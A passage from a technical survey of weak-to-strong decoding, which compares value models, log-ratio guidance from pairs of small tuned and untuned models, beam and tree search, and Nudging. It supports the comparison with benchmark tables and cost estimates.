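Two earlier methods avoid training a value model. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses a reward model's score on the unfinished text as V. On prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, this raised the average reward by about 20% over greedy decoding, although the same reward model both steered the decoding and scored the results. Strengthening the guidance raised the reward up to a point, then lowered it. Khanov and colleagues suggest that very strong guidance favors short-term reward over coherence.

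*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) scores complete answers instead of fragments. For each of ten candidate tokens, an already aligned model writes the rest of the answer, and a reward model scores the full text. The method uses an aligned model because values under π_S don't include the improvement that later steering will bring. GPT-4 rated *Transfer Q*'s answers as good as or better than those from an approximate version of Controlled Decoding in about two thirds of comparisons. But each value is based on a single completion, so a candidate can score well or badly by chance.

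Hu and colleagues included both methods in the test described earlier, which graded responses to harmful requests and ordinary instructions. The full results also separate the two losses for training a value model:

| Model and requests | No guide | ARGS | Transfer Q∗ | Standard loss | Aggregate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
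| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

On harmful requests, most of the gain came from using a trained value model at all. The standard loss raised Qwen's score by about 19 points, and the aggregate loss added another 3. The choice of loss mattered more on ordinary instructions, where it accounted for most of Qwen's improvement. Like ARGS, Transfer Q∗ was at a disadvantage because it used a smaller reward model than the one used to train the value models. The table also provides little evidence about whether weak models can guide stronger ones, because each value model was as large as the model it steered.

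### Retraining on text produced under guidance

Liu, Li and colleagues keep the standard loss and change the training text, so that the value model also learns from the better answers that guidance produces. Their method, iterative value refinement, works in rounds:

1. The current policy, which at first is π_S, writes four responses to each training prompt.
2. A reward model scores the responses, and the value model learns to predict the scores from every prefix.
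3. The program combines π_S with the new value model to form a guided policy, which writes the responses for the next round.

They found that two rounds were enough and a third added little. The earlier example with tokens A and B shows why a second round can help. A value model trained on π_S gives both tokens 0.5. One trained on text guided at λ = 4 gives A 0.98, and the system then chooses A with a probability of 0.87. The second round therefore favors the better branch, but slightly more than the exact optimum of 0.79.

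Liu, Li and colleagues tested this with a value model of 1 billion weights, using blockwise beam search. The figures are average rewards:

| Guide | Summaries (3B model) | Dialogue (8B model) |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| Value Augmented Sampling | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| Refinement, first round only | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Refinement, both rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The first round is in effect FUDGE with more responses per prompt, and the extra responses helped a little on both tasks. The second round added 0.3 on dialogue but only 0.05 on summaries. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the refined system to the unguided model 77.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for FUDGE and 72.5% for DPO, a common method of tuning the model itself. The whole procedure took about eight times as much training computation as FUDGE and half as much as DPO. FUDGE might also have improved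 with eight times the computation, so the comparison somewhat favors refinement.

### Reweighting the top k tokens

Once a value model exists, the most direct way to use it is to adjust each token's probability. For every token of the response:

1. The strong model reads the prefix and computes its next-token distribution.
2. The program keeps the k most likely tokens as candidates.
3. The value model scores the prefix with each candidate appended.
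4. The program multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(λV), rescales the results and samples one token.

Suppose the candidates are "Sure", "No" and "The", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. With λ = 2 the weights are 0.75, 1.81 and 0.54, and the new probabilities are 0.24, 0.58 and 0.18. *Value Augmented Sampling* keeps the tokens outside the top k, which other versions drop, and assigns them the average of the candidates' values.

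Generating each token takes one call to the strong model and k calls to the value model. Both models can cache their computation for the prefix, so each call to the value model processes only one new token. If a step takes m units of compute for the strong model and n for the value model, each token takes m + kn. With k = 10, a value model as large as the strong model multiplies the compute by 11, one a tenth of the size doubles it, and one a hundredth of the size adds 10%.

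The delay can be smaller than these figures because the program can score candidates in parallel. Khanov and colleagues measured a 1.9-fold increase in generation time with k = 10 and found little difference between k = 10 and k = 40. Liu, Li and colleagues reduced the delay by guiding only every second or fourth token. Guiding every token took 2.7 to 4.4 times as long as guiding every fourth, and the rewards were comparable. Hu and colleagues instead choose which tokens to guide by how uncertain the strong model is.

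Top-k reweighting also works on models available only through an API, if the API returns some token probabilities. *Value Augmented Sampling* trained a 1-billion-parameter value model on 8,000 of GPT-3.5's attempts to use a home-search tool, then used it to reweight the five most likely tokens returned by OpenAI's API. GPT-3.5's success rate rose from 17.4% to 27.9%, and from 62.8% to 84.5% when the prompt included a worked example. But in every version, the value model mainly chooses among tokens that are already likely under the strong model, and it can't supply an answer that the strong model would almost never begin.

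### Choosing among blocks

The value model can instead score longer blocks of text. The blockwise method of Mudgal and colleagues keeps the best of K blocks at each step. Liu, Li and colleagues use blockwise beam search, which keeps B unfinished responses at once. The strong model writes B new blocks for each response, and the value model scores all B² results. The program keeps the best B and repeats until the responses are complete, then returns the one with the highest value. Because it keeps several responses, the search can recover when an early score was wrong.

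The two procedures divide the work between the models very differently. For a response of 128 tokens, the costs are roughly as follows:

| Procedure | Tokens written by large models | Scorings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 128 | 0 |
| Top-k reweighting, k = 10 | 128 | 1,280 |
| Blockwise best-of-4, blocks of 16 | 512 | 32 |
| Blockwise beam search, B = 4, blocks of 16 | 2,048 | 128 |
| Best-of-16 | 2,048 | 16 |
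| Transfer Q∗, k = 10 | about 81,000 | 1,280 |

The extra computation in top-k reweighting comes from the value model, so this method benefits most from keeping that model small. Blockwise methods require extra computation from the strong model instead, because it generates many blocks that are discarded. However, they need only sampled text, so they work even when a service doesn't provide probabilities.

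Blockwise selection also has no λ, so the number of candidates and the block length determine how strongly it steers. The upper bound on KL divergence for best-of-N applies to each block, so best-of-4 over eight blocks can reach about 5.1 (8 × 0.64), compared with 0.64 for best-of-4 over whole responses. Even so, Mudgal and colleagues found that blockwise selection improved helpfulness and harmlessness substantially, while reweighting single tokens barely helped. A likely reason is that two blocks of 16 tokens differ more in content than two prefixes that differ by one token, so a noisy value model can rank them more reliably.

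### Probes on the strong model's hidden states

A value model can be even smaller if it uses the strong model's computations instead of processing the text itself. As the strong model processes a prefix, it computes hidden states, which are lists of numbers that summarize the prefix. A probe is a small network, sometimes a single layer, that predicts the value from these hidden states. It takes almost no compute to run, but developers need access to the strong model's internals, and they must train a new probe for each strong model because the numbers have different meanings in different models.

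The information also has to be present in the layer the probe reads. Yang and Klein compared FUDGE with PPLM, an earlier method that trains shallow predictors on the language model's last hidden layer and uses them to adjust the model's internal states. PPLM completed none of the couplets. Its predictors judged meter and rhyme very poorly, and Yang and Klein suspect that the last layer did not hold this information in an accessible form.

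Probes suit blockwise selection better than top-k reweighting. In blockwise selection, the strong model has already processed every block, so its hidden states are available. In top-k reweighting, the strong model would have to process each of ten candidate tokens before a probe could score them, which would remove most of the compute saving.

### Guiding larger models

A value model that reads text can guide a model it was not trained for. The main tests of small value models on larger language models are these:

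| Value model | Source of its training responses | Largest model guided |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XXS (Mudgal and colleagues) | PaLM 2-XXS | PaLM 2-S |
| Pythia 1B (*Value Augmented Sampling*) | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 7B |
| Llama-3.2 1B (Liu, Li and colleagues) | Llama-3.2 3B | Llama-3 8B |
| Qwen3 4B (Hu and colleagues) | Existing datasets | Qwen3 14B |

Mudgal and colleagues used value models trained for the smallest PaLM 2 to guide two larger versions. Blockwise selection still performed about as well as best-of-N, both when the goal was longer responses and when it was helpfulness and harmlessness. Google has not published the models' sizes, so the difference in size is unknown. In *Value Augmented Sampling*, a 7-billion-weight model guided by a 1-billion-weight value model beat the unguided model 68% of the time, though larger value models did better. The small value model had learned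 from the 7-billion-weight model's responses, so the result shows that a small network can store a larger model's value function, but leaves open whether one model's value function works for another.

Liu, Li and colleagues tested the second question more directly. They trained a value model on responses from a model with 3 billion weights and used it to guide models of three sizes on general instructions:

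| Average reward | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | −7.71 | 1.56 | 7.67 |
| With guidance | 3.78 | 13.34 | 20.42 |
| Gain | 11.49 | 11.78 | 12.75 |

The gain was slightly larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the model that supplied the data. Hu and colleagues likewise report that 4-billion-parameter value models improved Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and that a 3-billion-parameter one improved Llama-3.1-8B. The best results often came from guiding an even smaller share of tokens than when the value model and the guided model were the same size.

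The larger models are only 2.7 times (8 billion versus 3 billion weights) and 3.5 times (14 billion versus 4 billion) the size of the smaller ones. Models this close in size, from the same or neighboring generations of one family, tend to continue a prefix in similar ways, so the values of one should roughly fit the other. The results don't show what would happen with a factor of 100, or with a strong model that can solve problems the smaller one cannot.

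Liu, Li and colleagues also did not report an important control, the 8-billion-weight model's score with a value model trained on its own responses. Without it, we can't tell whether the gain of 12.75 is nearly all that guidance can achieve or only part of it. Blockwise beam search also makes the value model's task easier, since the value model only has to rank blocks correctly and the stronger model generates better blocks to choose from.

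In both studies, the small value models learned from a reward model with 8 billion weights, as large as some of the models they guided, so the supervision wasn't weak either. The value models approximate the reward model's scores with less computation. This is useful, but the studies provide little evidence about whether a weak model can guide a stronger one whose answers it can't assess.

A safety experiment by Liu, Li and colleagues comes closer to the missing control, though it varies the policy and keeps the size fixed. They trained one value model on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has safety training, and another on responses from a version of Llama 3 modified to remove its refusals. They then guided each language model with each value model on prompts designed to defeat safety training. The modified model answered safely 65.3% of the time without guidance, 81.0% with the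 safety-trained model's values and 86.2% with its own, so the other model's values gave about three quarters of the improvement. The safety-trained model went from 92.9% to 96.1% with its own values and 97.5% with the modified model's. The difference between those two guided results is only about three of the 200 test prompts, but the researchers suggest that the modified model's more varied answers may have made better training data.

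## Reading a value from two small models' probabilities

It is often possible to get values without training a value model. Many developers publish a small model from both before and after preference tuning, and the difference between the two versions' log-probabilities contains a value function. Values obtained this way are called implicit, while those from a trained value model are called explicit.

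### The log-ratio identity

Suppose developers tune a small model π_W0 into π_W and reach the exact optimum for a reward r at strength λ. The token-level formula for that optimum, with its denominator written out, is

π_W(a | s) = π_W0(a | s) × exp(λ V_soft(s + a)) / exp(λ V_soft(s))

The denominator comes from the definition of the soft value, because the average of exp(λ V_soft) over the possible next tokens is exp(λ V_soft) of the current prefix. Taking logarithms gives

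log π_W(a | s) − log π_W0(a | s) = λ × [ V_soft(s + a) − V_soft(s) ]

The log-ratio for one token therefore measures how much that token raised or lowered the soft value. When a program adds up the log-ratios of the first t tokens, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. This is known as a telescoping sum, and only its two ends remain:

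log π_W(y₁…y_t | x) − log π_W0(y₁…y_t | x) = λ × [ V_soft(x, y₁…y_t) − V_soft(x) ]

For a finished response, the first value on the right is the reward itself.

The earlier example with tokens A and B shows the cancellation. In that example, λ = 4 and the untuned model gives each token a probability of 0.5. A leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance, and B always leads to a reward of 0.5. The soft value of the prompt is 0.717.

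| Text so far | Log-ratio of the last token | Running sum | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.831 |
| A, then success | 0.67 | 1.13 | 1 |
| A, then failure | −3.33 | −2.87 | 0 |
| B | −0.87 | −0.87 | 0.5 |

Each running sum is four times the difference between the soft value and 0.717.

The sum leaves both λ and the value of the prompt unknown. The prompt's value is the same for all its continuations but differs between prompts, so the sums can rank continuations of the same prompt, but a fixed cut-off would mean something different for every prompt. As for λ, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* that neither the scale of the reward nor the size of the KL penalty used in training can be determined from two published checkpoints.

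Real tuning never reaches the exact optimum. Most of the pairs in this literature come from DPO, which fits the Bradley-Terry model to preference data with the log-ratio of each finished response in place of a reward. Any language model is still the optimal policy for some reward, and the identity holds exactly for that reward, but it may differ from the one the developers wanted. If DPO trained the small model to write longer answers, the implicit value will be higher for prefixes that lead to long answers.

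The soft value in the identity is an average over completions by the weak model π_W0, so it can be a poor guide for a strong model that would finish the same prefix differently.

### Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning

The most direct use of the pair is to multiply the strong model's probabilities by the ratio:

π(a | s) ∝ π_S(a | s) × π_W(a | s) / π_W0(a | s)

Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as emulated fine-tuning, and Alisa Liu and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as proxy-tuning. Both names describe its aim, to approximate the result of tuning the strong model directly. By the identity, the method is the reweighting rule exp(λV), where V is the weak model's soft value.

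Suppose the strong model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the tuned weak model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and the untuned weak model gives them 0.5 each. The ratios of tuned to untuned probabilities are 0.4 and 1.6. Multiplying these by the strong model's probabilities gives 0.24 and 0.64, which rescale to about 0.27 and 0.73. The second token's probability is below the tuned weak model's 0.8 because the strong model gave the first token a higher probability. An exponent on the ratio sets the strength of the guidance. Squaring the ratio raises the second token's probability to about 0.91.

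The same arithmetic can lower a model's safety as well as raise it, depending on what the tuning changed.

One pass through each small model scores every token in the vocabulary. Top-k reweighting with an explicit value model needs a separate evaluation for each candidate, so the implicit value takes considerably less computation at the token level. However, both small models must run for every token generated.

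The product is only an approximation, even if the implied reward is right. The exact optimum over whole responses is π_S(y | x) multiplied by the ratio for the whole response. Sampling from it token by token requires another factor, the average ratio for the rest of the response, taken over the strong model's completions. This average is exactly 1 if the strong model and the untuned weak model are the same. Emulated fine-tuning always treats it as 1, which is equivalent to using the weak model's values.

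The ratio is also unreliable for rare tokens. If tuning raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, though the change may be noise. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) studied a more extreme rule that picks the token with the highest ratio and ignores its ordinary probability. Alone, this rule usually produces degenerate text, because words that grammar requires are likely under both models and so have ratios near 1. They consider only tokens whose probability under the tuned model is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. With this filter, the rule earned a higher average reward than emulated fine-tuning for all four models on all six preference datasets they tested. The rule compares a tuned model with its own untuned version, so the result concerns how to use a log-ratio and doesn't test whether one can guide a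 larger model.

Multiplying probabilities token by token requires all three models to share a vocabulary. If one model treats "unhappy" as a single token and another splits it into "un" and "happy", there is no matching probability to multiply unless a method first translates between the vocabularies. In practice, this mostly limits the small models to the strong model's family.

### Weak-to-strong search

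Zhou and colleagues avoid this limit by using the running sum to rank pieces of text. Their method, chunk-level beam search, is blockwise beam search with the log-ratio in place of a trained value model. It keeps W unfinished responses (the beam width). In each round, it samples K continuations (the number of successors) for each response, each L tokens long (the chunk length). The tuned and untuned weak models then compute the log-probability of each of the W × K candidates from the start of the response, and the method keeps the W candidates with the largest log-ratio.

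The strong model's chunks are text, so the program can retokenize them with the weak models' vocabulary. Like other blockwise methods, this one works through an API that returns only text.

If each chunk were one token and every possible token were a successor, the method would be standard beam search on the log-ratio. Zhou and colleagues instead sample only a few successor chunks from the strong model. This keeps the search close to what that model would have written and limits the KL divergence without an explicit penalty.

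Zhou and colleagues first tested the method with GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, as the guide. On summaries of Reddit posts, it clearly beat emulated fine-tuning and best-of-16, and nearly matched direct tuning of the large models. On film reviews, emulated fine-tuning did better where the vocabularies matched, but only at its best setting, which raised the ratio to the fourth power. They suggest that a positive review mainly requires changing single words, such as "hate" to "love", while a good summary depends on longer stretches of text. The best search settings fit this explanation. With 16 candidates per step, keeping one response and trying 16 continuations worked best for reviews, while keeping eight responses and trying two continuations of each worked best for summaries. Short chunks worked best for reviews and medium ones for summaries.

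The harder test was AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Zhou and colleagues used two published pairs as guides and trained nothing. The tuned Zephyr model, with 7 billion weights, wins 13.2% of comparisons, and the tuned Tulu 2 model, of the same size, wins 9.5%. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent, with best-of-N using the same log-ratio as its score and the same number of candidates:

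| Strong model | Unguided | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

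The Zephyr guide, which itself wins about 10% of comparisons, raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate from 34.4% to 37.9% and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's from 16.0% to 20.1%. Much of the gain comes from having several responses to choose from, as best-of-4 accounts for 2.2 of the 3.5 points on Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 3.6 of the 4.1 points on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct API had to reprocess the whole text at each step, so the search used 100-token chunks, which made it resemble best-of-4. Some differences between search and best-of-4 are within the sampling error of 805 prompts, but search scored higher in all ten comparisons.

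Search alone doesn't explain the gains. When Zhou and colleagues ran beam search on the strong models' own probabilities, the win rate rose slightly for two of the four models and fell for the other two. Emulated fine-tuning, which applied only to the two Llama 2 models because they share the guides' vocabulary, changed their win rates by just −1.0 to +0.4 points.

Tuning barely raised the Tulu model's length-controlled win rate, from 9.0% to 9.5%, yet the Tulu pair improved Llama-3-70B-Instruct more than the Zephyr pair did. The same tuning did greatly raise the model's average score from a separate reward model, from −1.07 to 0.74. A guide's overall quality is therefore a poor indication of how well it will steer, because the subtraction removes most of what the tuned and untuned models share.

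With the search, the 70-billion-parameter models and GPT-3.5 generated four times as many tokens as for an ordinary response, and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models generated 16 times as many. AlpacaEval 2 also measures preferences, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the search helps on tasks with a correct answer.

### Tree search and the power assumption

Beam search discards a candidate permanently once it falls out of the best W. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, use the same implicit value in a Monte Carlo tree search, which can return to a branch it had neglected. At each step down the tree, the program chooses the branch with the highest

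R + c × P × √N_parent / (1 + N) × (1 + w × H)

Here R is the best log-ratio sum found so far in the branch, and P is the strong model's probability for the branch. N and N_parent count the visits to the branch and to its parent. H is the entropy of the strong model's next-token distribution, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The constants c and w control how much the search explores. At the end of the path, the strong model generates K new chunks, the weak pair scores them, and the program passes the best score back up the tree. After the last round, the program takes complete responses from the most promising branches and returns the one with the highest total log-ratio.

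With the GPT-2 pair as guide, the tree search raised Llama-3-8B's summarization score from 1.57 to 2.19. Ding and colleagues describe this as a rise from 1.89, but that is the score of chunk-level beam search. The tree search had the best score for seven of the eight models they tested on summaries. On film reviews, it raised Llama-3-8B's score from 2.25 to 4.78, while DPO on the model itself gave 4.82. The comparison with beam search is somewhat uneven, since Ding and colleagues report the tree search's best result over several settings of c (and of chunk length for summaries) but use fixed settings for beam search.

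The paper's tests of separate components suggest that passing back the best score matters most. Replacing it with the average score of the branches lowered the summarization result for Llama-3-8B from 2.18 to 1.46. Leaving out the entropy term, which the paper presents as a main contribution, lowered it only to 2.12.

The results on general instructions are mixed. With a guide pair of 1 billion weights, beam search beat tree search on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, according to both reward models used for grading. A very weak guide can evidently make a well-tuned model worse, since tree search with a pair of half a billion weights lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores from 1.45 to 1.14 on one reward model and from 1.12 to 1.04 on the other.

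Ding and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the weak pair should be a good guide. They assume that the tuned weak model's distribution over responses equals the tuned strong model's distribution raised to some power α and rescaled, and that the untuned models are related in the same way with the same α. The weak log-ratio then equals α times the strong one plus a constant, so the two ratios rank responses in the same order.

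This assumption is very strong. Raising a distribution to a positive power makes it sharper or flatter but keeps the probabilities in the same order. The weak model would therefore be the strong model at a different temperature, with the same most likely answer to every question, and there would be little reason to use the strong model. The small example above violates the assumption. The strong model gave the two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the untuned weak model gave them 0.5 each, which would require α = 0.

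The paper's own results also count against it. If the weak log-ratio ranked responses in the same order as the true reward, choosing the best of 16 by that ratio could never lower the average reward. On summaries, it did so for three of the eight models:

| Average reward on summaries | Unguided | Best-of-16 by the weak log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2.14 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.73 | 1.60 |
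| Llama-3-8B | 1.57 | 1.43 |

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that real models may deviate from the assumption and add an error term, which does no harm if it is small compared with the differences between candidates. The theory was supposed to establish whether it is small, but leaves this open. The tree search did improve all three of these models, so the weak log-ratio can be useful without ranking responses perfectly.

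### Joining implicit and explicit values

Liu and colleagues combine implicit and explicit values in a method they call Integrated Value Guidance. For each token, the program multiplies the strong model's probabilities by the implicit ratio, as in emulated fine-tuning. Every 30 tokens, a trained value model ranks the candidate chunks, as in blockwise beam search.

They chose this division after testing each kind of value in each role. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, with the Tulu pair as the implicit value and two responses kept at a time:

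| Guidance | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-2-70B-chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 25.6 |
| Implicit value on tokens | 10.1 | 16.1 | 19.6 | 25.3 |
| Implicit value on chunks | 12.0 | 18.6 | 22.8 | 28.6 |
| Explicit value on chunks | 13.8 | 19.3 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Implicit on tokens, explicit on chunks | 16.5 | 20.7 | 26.5 | 33.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the explicit value on chunks. Adding the implicit value on tokens raised the win rate for three models and lowered it for Mistral-7B. A second set of tests compared the two kinds of value more fairly by deriving both from Llama-2-7B and the same preference data. The explicit value still ranked chunks better for all four models. Combining the two values did better than explicit chunk search alone on the two Llama models and worse on the other two.

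The fourth combination, an explicit value on single tokens, could make answers much worse. Mistral-7B's average score on one reward model fell from 2.05 to −8.01. Liu and colleagues have no theory of why the implicit value suits tokens and the explicit value suits chunks. One possible reason is that the sum of log-ratios accumulates the error from each token and gets noisier as the text grows, while a value model makes a new estimate from the whole prefix.

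Computing the implicit value also took most of the added time, because two extra models had to run at every token. Liu and colleagues conclude that chunk search alone may be more efficient in practice.

### Training a small model to give token rewards

The log-ratio comes from models trained for another purpose, whereas GenARM (Xu et al., 2025) trains a small language model π_R as a guide. It defines a response's reward as the sum of the log-probabilities that π_R gives its tokens, and fits these rewards to preference data with the Bradley-Terry model. While the strong model generates text, the program raises π_R's probabilities to a power that sets the strength of the guidance, then multiplies the strong model's probabilities by the result. This works like emulated fine-tuning without the untuned copy, so it needs only one small model.

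In *LLMdoctor*, Shen, Mao and colleagues object to this kind of training because each preference label covers a whole response, so the model has to divide one total among all the tokens. It may, for example, give "and" or "the" a high reward only to raise the preferred response's total. The aggregate loss for value models has the same weakness, since it also constrains only a summary of the token scores.

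Their alternative takes token rewards from the strong model, which they call the patient, and uses them to train a small "doctor" model. The first stage works through a set of preferred and rejected responses:

1. The patient reads each response under two instructions, one asking for helpful, accurate and polite answers and the other for less helpful ones with important information left out.
2. For each token, the program takes the absolute difference between the two log-probabilities, divides it by the average difference for the response and squeezes the result into a range from 0 to 1.
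3. Tokens above a threshold receive this number as a reward in preferred responses and its negative in rejected ones. All other tokens receive zero.

This puts the rewards on fewer tokens, but their sign still comes from the label on the whole response. If a preferred answer contains a rude phrase, its probability will differ greatly between the two instructions. The phrase then counts as important and receives a positive reward.

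In the second stage, the doctor learns next-token probabilities together with a positive number F for each prefix, which depends partly on the token rewards. Training requires that, between any two points m and n in a response, the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to log F(n) − log F(m). This sum telescopes again, with log F as the value. A response of 100 tokens has 5,050 such pairs, so one response provides many more training constraints than a single preference label. A second loss makes the doctor's value estimates higher after tokens with higher rewards.

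During decoding, the program multiplies powers of the patient's and the doctor's probabilities. Shen and colleagues report that LLMdoctor outperformed earlier methods that leave the strong model frozen, and even DPO. They also argue that guides trained like GenARM eventually make the large model imitate the small one, which limits its performance. This is a risk when the guidance is strong, but where π_R gives the candidates equal probabilities, the strong model's own probabilities determine the choice. LLMdoctor faces the same risk because it uses the same kind of product. Both methods also require the small and large models to share a vocabulary.

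### Training the ratio into the strong model

Two papers from 2026 use the log-ratio from the same pair of small models to train the strong model. This is an alternative to weak-to-strong decoding, which keeps the strong model frozen.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses the pair of small models to generate training responses. Each token's score is log π_W minus a fraction of log π_W0, and unlikely tokens are excluded. The resulting text reflects the tuning more strongly than the tuned model's ordinary output. The strong model first learns to reproduce these responses, then learns through DPO to prefer them to its own.

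With guide pairs of 3 billion weights, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.3% to 43.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 28.1% to 38.3% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first stage alone reached 38.7% and 33.7%. The same kind of training on the tuned small model's ordinary responses reached only 33.0% and 28.7%, so the subtraction improved the data considerably. Scores on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than one point.

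However, the guides were not very weak. The tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model won 31.4% of comparisons, more than the 8-billion-parameter model it helped to train did. The gains also shrank when the weak model was much smaller than the strong one.

Feng and colleagues' method, Direct-OPD, uses the log-ratio as a reward. The strong model writes responses, and the weak pair computes the log-ratio for the most likely tokens at each position. Training makes tokens with positive log-ratios more likely and those with negative log-ratios less likely, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original strong model. In its ideal form, the method reaches the whole-response optimum that emulated fine-tuning approximates. In practice, Direct-OPD also credits each token only with its own log-ratio and ignores those of later tokens.

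They tested it on competition mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. Their main pair was a model of 1.5 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, which had raised its score on the AIME 2024 problems from 28.5% to 51.3%. Applying the difference to three other models gave these results:

| Strong model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% |
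| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% |

The last two were already better than the tuned small model, so copying it could do little to improve them. When Feng and colleagues trained R1-Distill-7B to imitate the tuned model directly, its score fell to about 50%. The change that tuning made in a weak model can therefore carry over to hard reasoning, even when the weak model's answers are worse than the strong model's.

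The ratio was reliable only within limits. In one comparison, training on the first 2,000 tokens of each response gave an average score of 48.8%, while training on the first 6,000 gave 45.6%. Feng and colleagues suggest that text late in a long response is unlike anything the small models would generate, so the ratio there is large but not meaningful. A higher total ratio also didn't always lead to more correct answers, and the best KL penalty differed between pairs of models. Decoding methods that use the same ratio would probably have the same problems, since they also have no access to the correct answers.

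Reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-weight model for 1,500 steps took about 320 hours on 32 A100 chips, or 10,240 chip-hours. The same number of steps on the 1.5-billion-weight model took half as long, and transferring the result took about 4 hours on 8 chips, or 32 chip-hours. Training the small model and transferring the result therefore takes about half as much compute as training the large model directly, and Feng and colleagues found that it also gave better scores for the same number of steps. If a suitable pair of small models already exists, only the transfer is needed, which takes 32 chip-hours.

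On AlpacaEval 2, weak-to-strong search with the Zephyr guide added 4.3 points to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and contrastive training added 10.2. These gains are hard to compare directly because the training used a much better guide and the two papers report different starting scores for the same model. Search also adds computation to every response, while training is done once. If an ordinary response takes one chip-second, a search with four candidates adds at least three more. At three extra chip-seconds per response, 32 chip-hours of training would use as much computation as searching adds over about 38,000 responses, so a busy service would soon save money by training. Search remains an option for models that developers can reach only through an API, and it can use a different guide for each request.

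## Letting the weak model write some of the tokens

A weak model can also steer a strong one by writing part of the response itself instead of supplying a value. The strong model treats those words as part of its prefix and continues from them. The models usually exchange text, so most of these methods work even when their vocabularies differ. However, a token the weak model writes goes into the response even if the strong model gave it almost no probability.

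### Nudging

The simplest version is Nudging, in which a small aligned model guides a large base model. Fei and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. The strong model writes until its most likely next token has a probability below a threshold τ, usually 0.3 or 0.4.
2. The guide reads the text so far and writes a short continuation.
3. If the continuation reaches the end of the answer, the program adds all of it and stops. Otherwise, it keeps only the first word, and the strong model resumes.

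One example asks how many of 43 children did not make the basketball team if the school called back 26. Llama-2-70B on its own immediately answers 21. With Llama-2-13B-chat as the guide, the answer opens with "Sure, I'd". A little later the guide adds "So, let's", which leads the strong model to work through the problem and reach 17.

The rule relies on base models being uncertain where alignment would change their output. To check this, Fei and colleagues had aligned models answer questions and looked for positions where the aligned model's token was not among the base model's three most likely. For Llama-2-70B on arithmetic, over 80% of these positions fell below a threshold of 0.5, compared with only 11% of all positions. Small aligned models also tended to agree with large ones at these positions. On arithmetic, the large model's token was among the small model's top three 83% of the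 time in the Llama-2 family, but only 38% of the time for OLMo.

The table gives average scores, in percent, on 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge without worked examples in the prompt:

| | Llama-2 | Gemma-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 33.8 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| Small aligned model (the guide) | 42.5 | 55.7 | 31.3 |
| Large base model with Nudging | 57.9 | 70.3 | 40.8 |
| Large aligned model | 56.7 | 74.4 | 39.2 |

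On one task, joining the last letters of several words, Gemma-2-27B scored 6.7% alone and its guide 4.7%, but together they scored 86.0%. The base models' low scores mostly reflect trouble following instructions that come without examples. Given only instructions, Gemma-2-27B solved 6.7% of the grade-school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, and with Nudging it solved 74.6%. *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports 82.6% for the same base model with four worked examples in the prompt, so Nudging brought out an ability the model already had.

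Larger guides barely improved the results, while larger strong models improved them substantially. Nudging outperformed proxy-tuning by 5 to 10 points in each model family. It can also combine models from different families. With Llama-2-7B-chat as the guide, Gemma-2-27B solved 65.3% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 48.5% for Llama-2-70B-chat. Developers could therefore reuse an old guide when a better base model appears.

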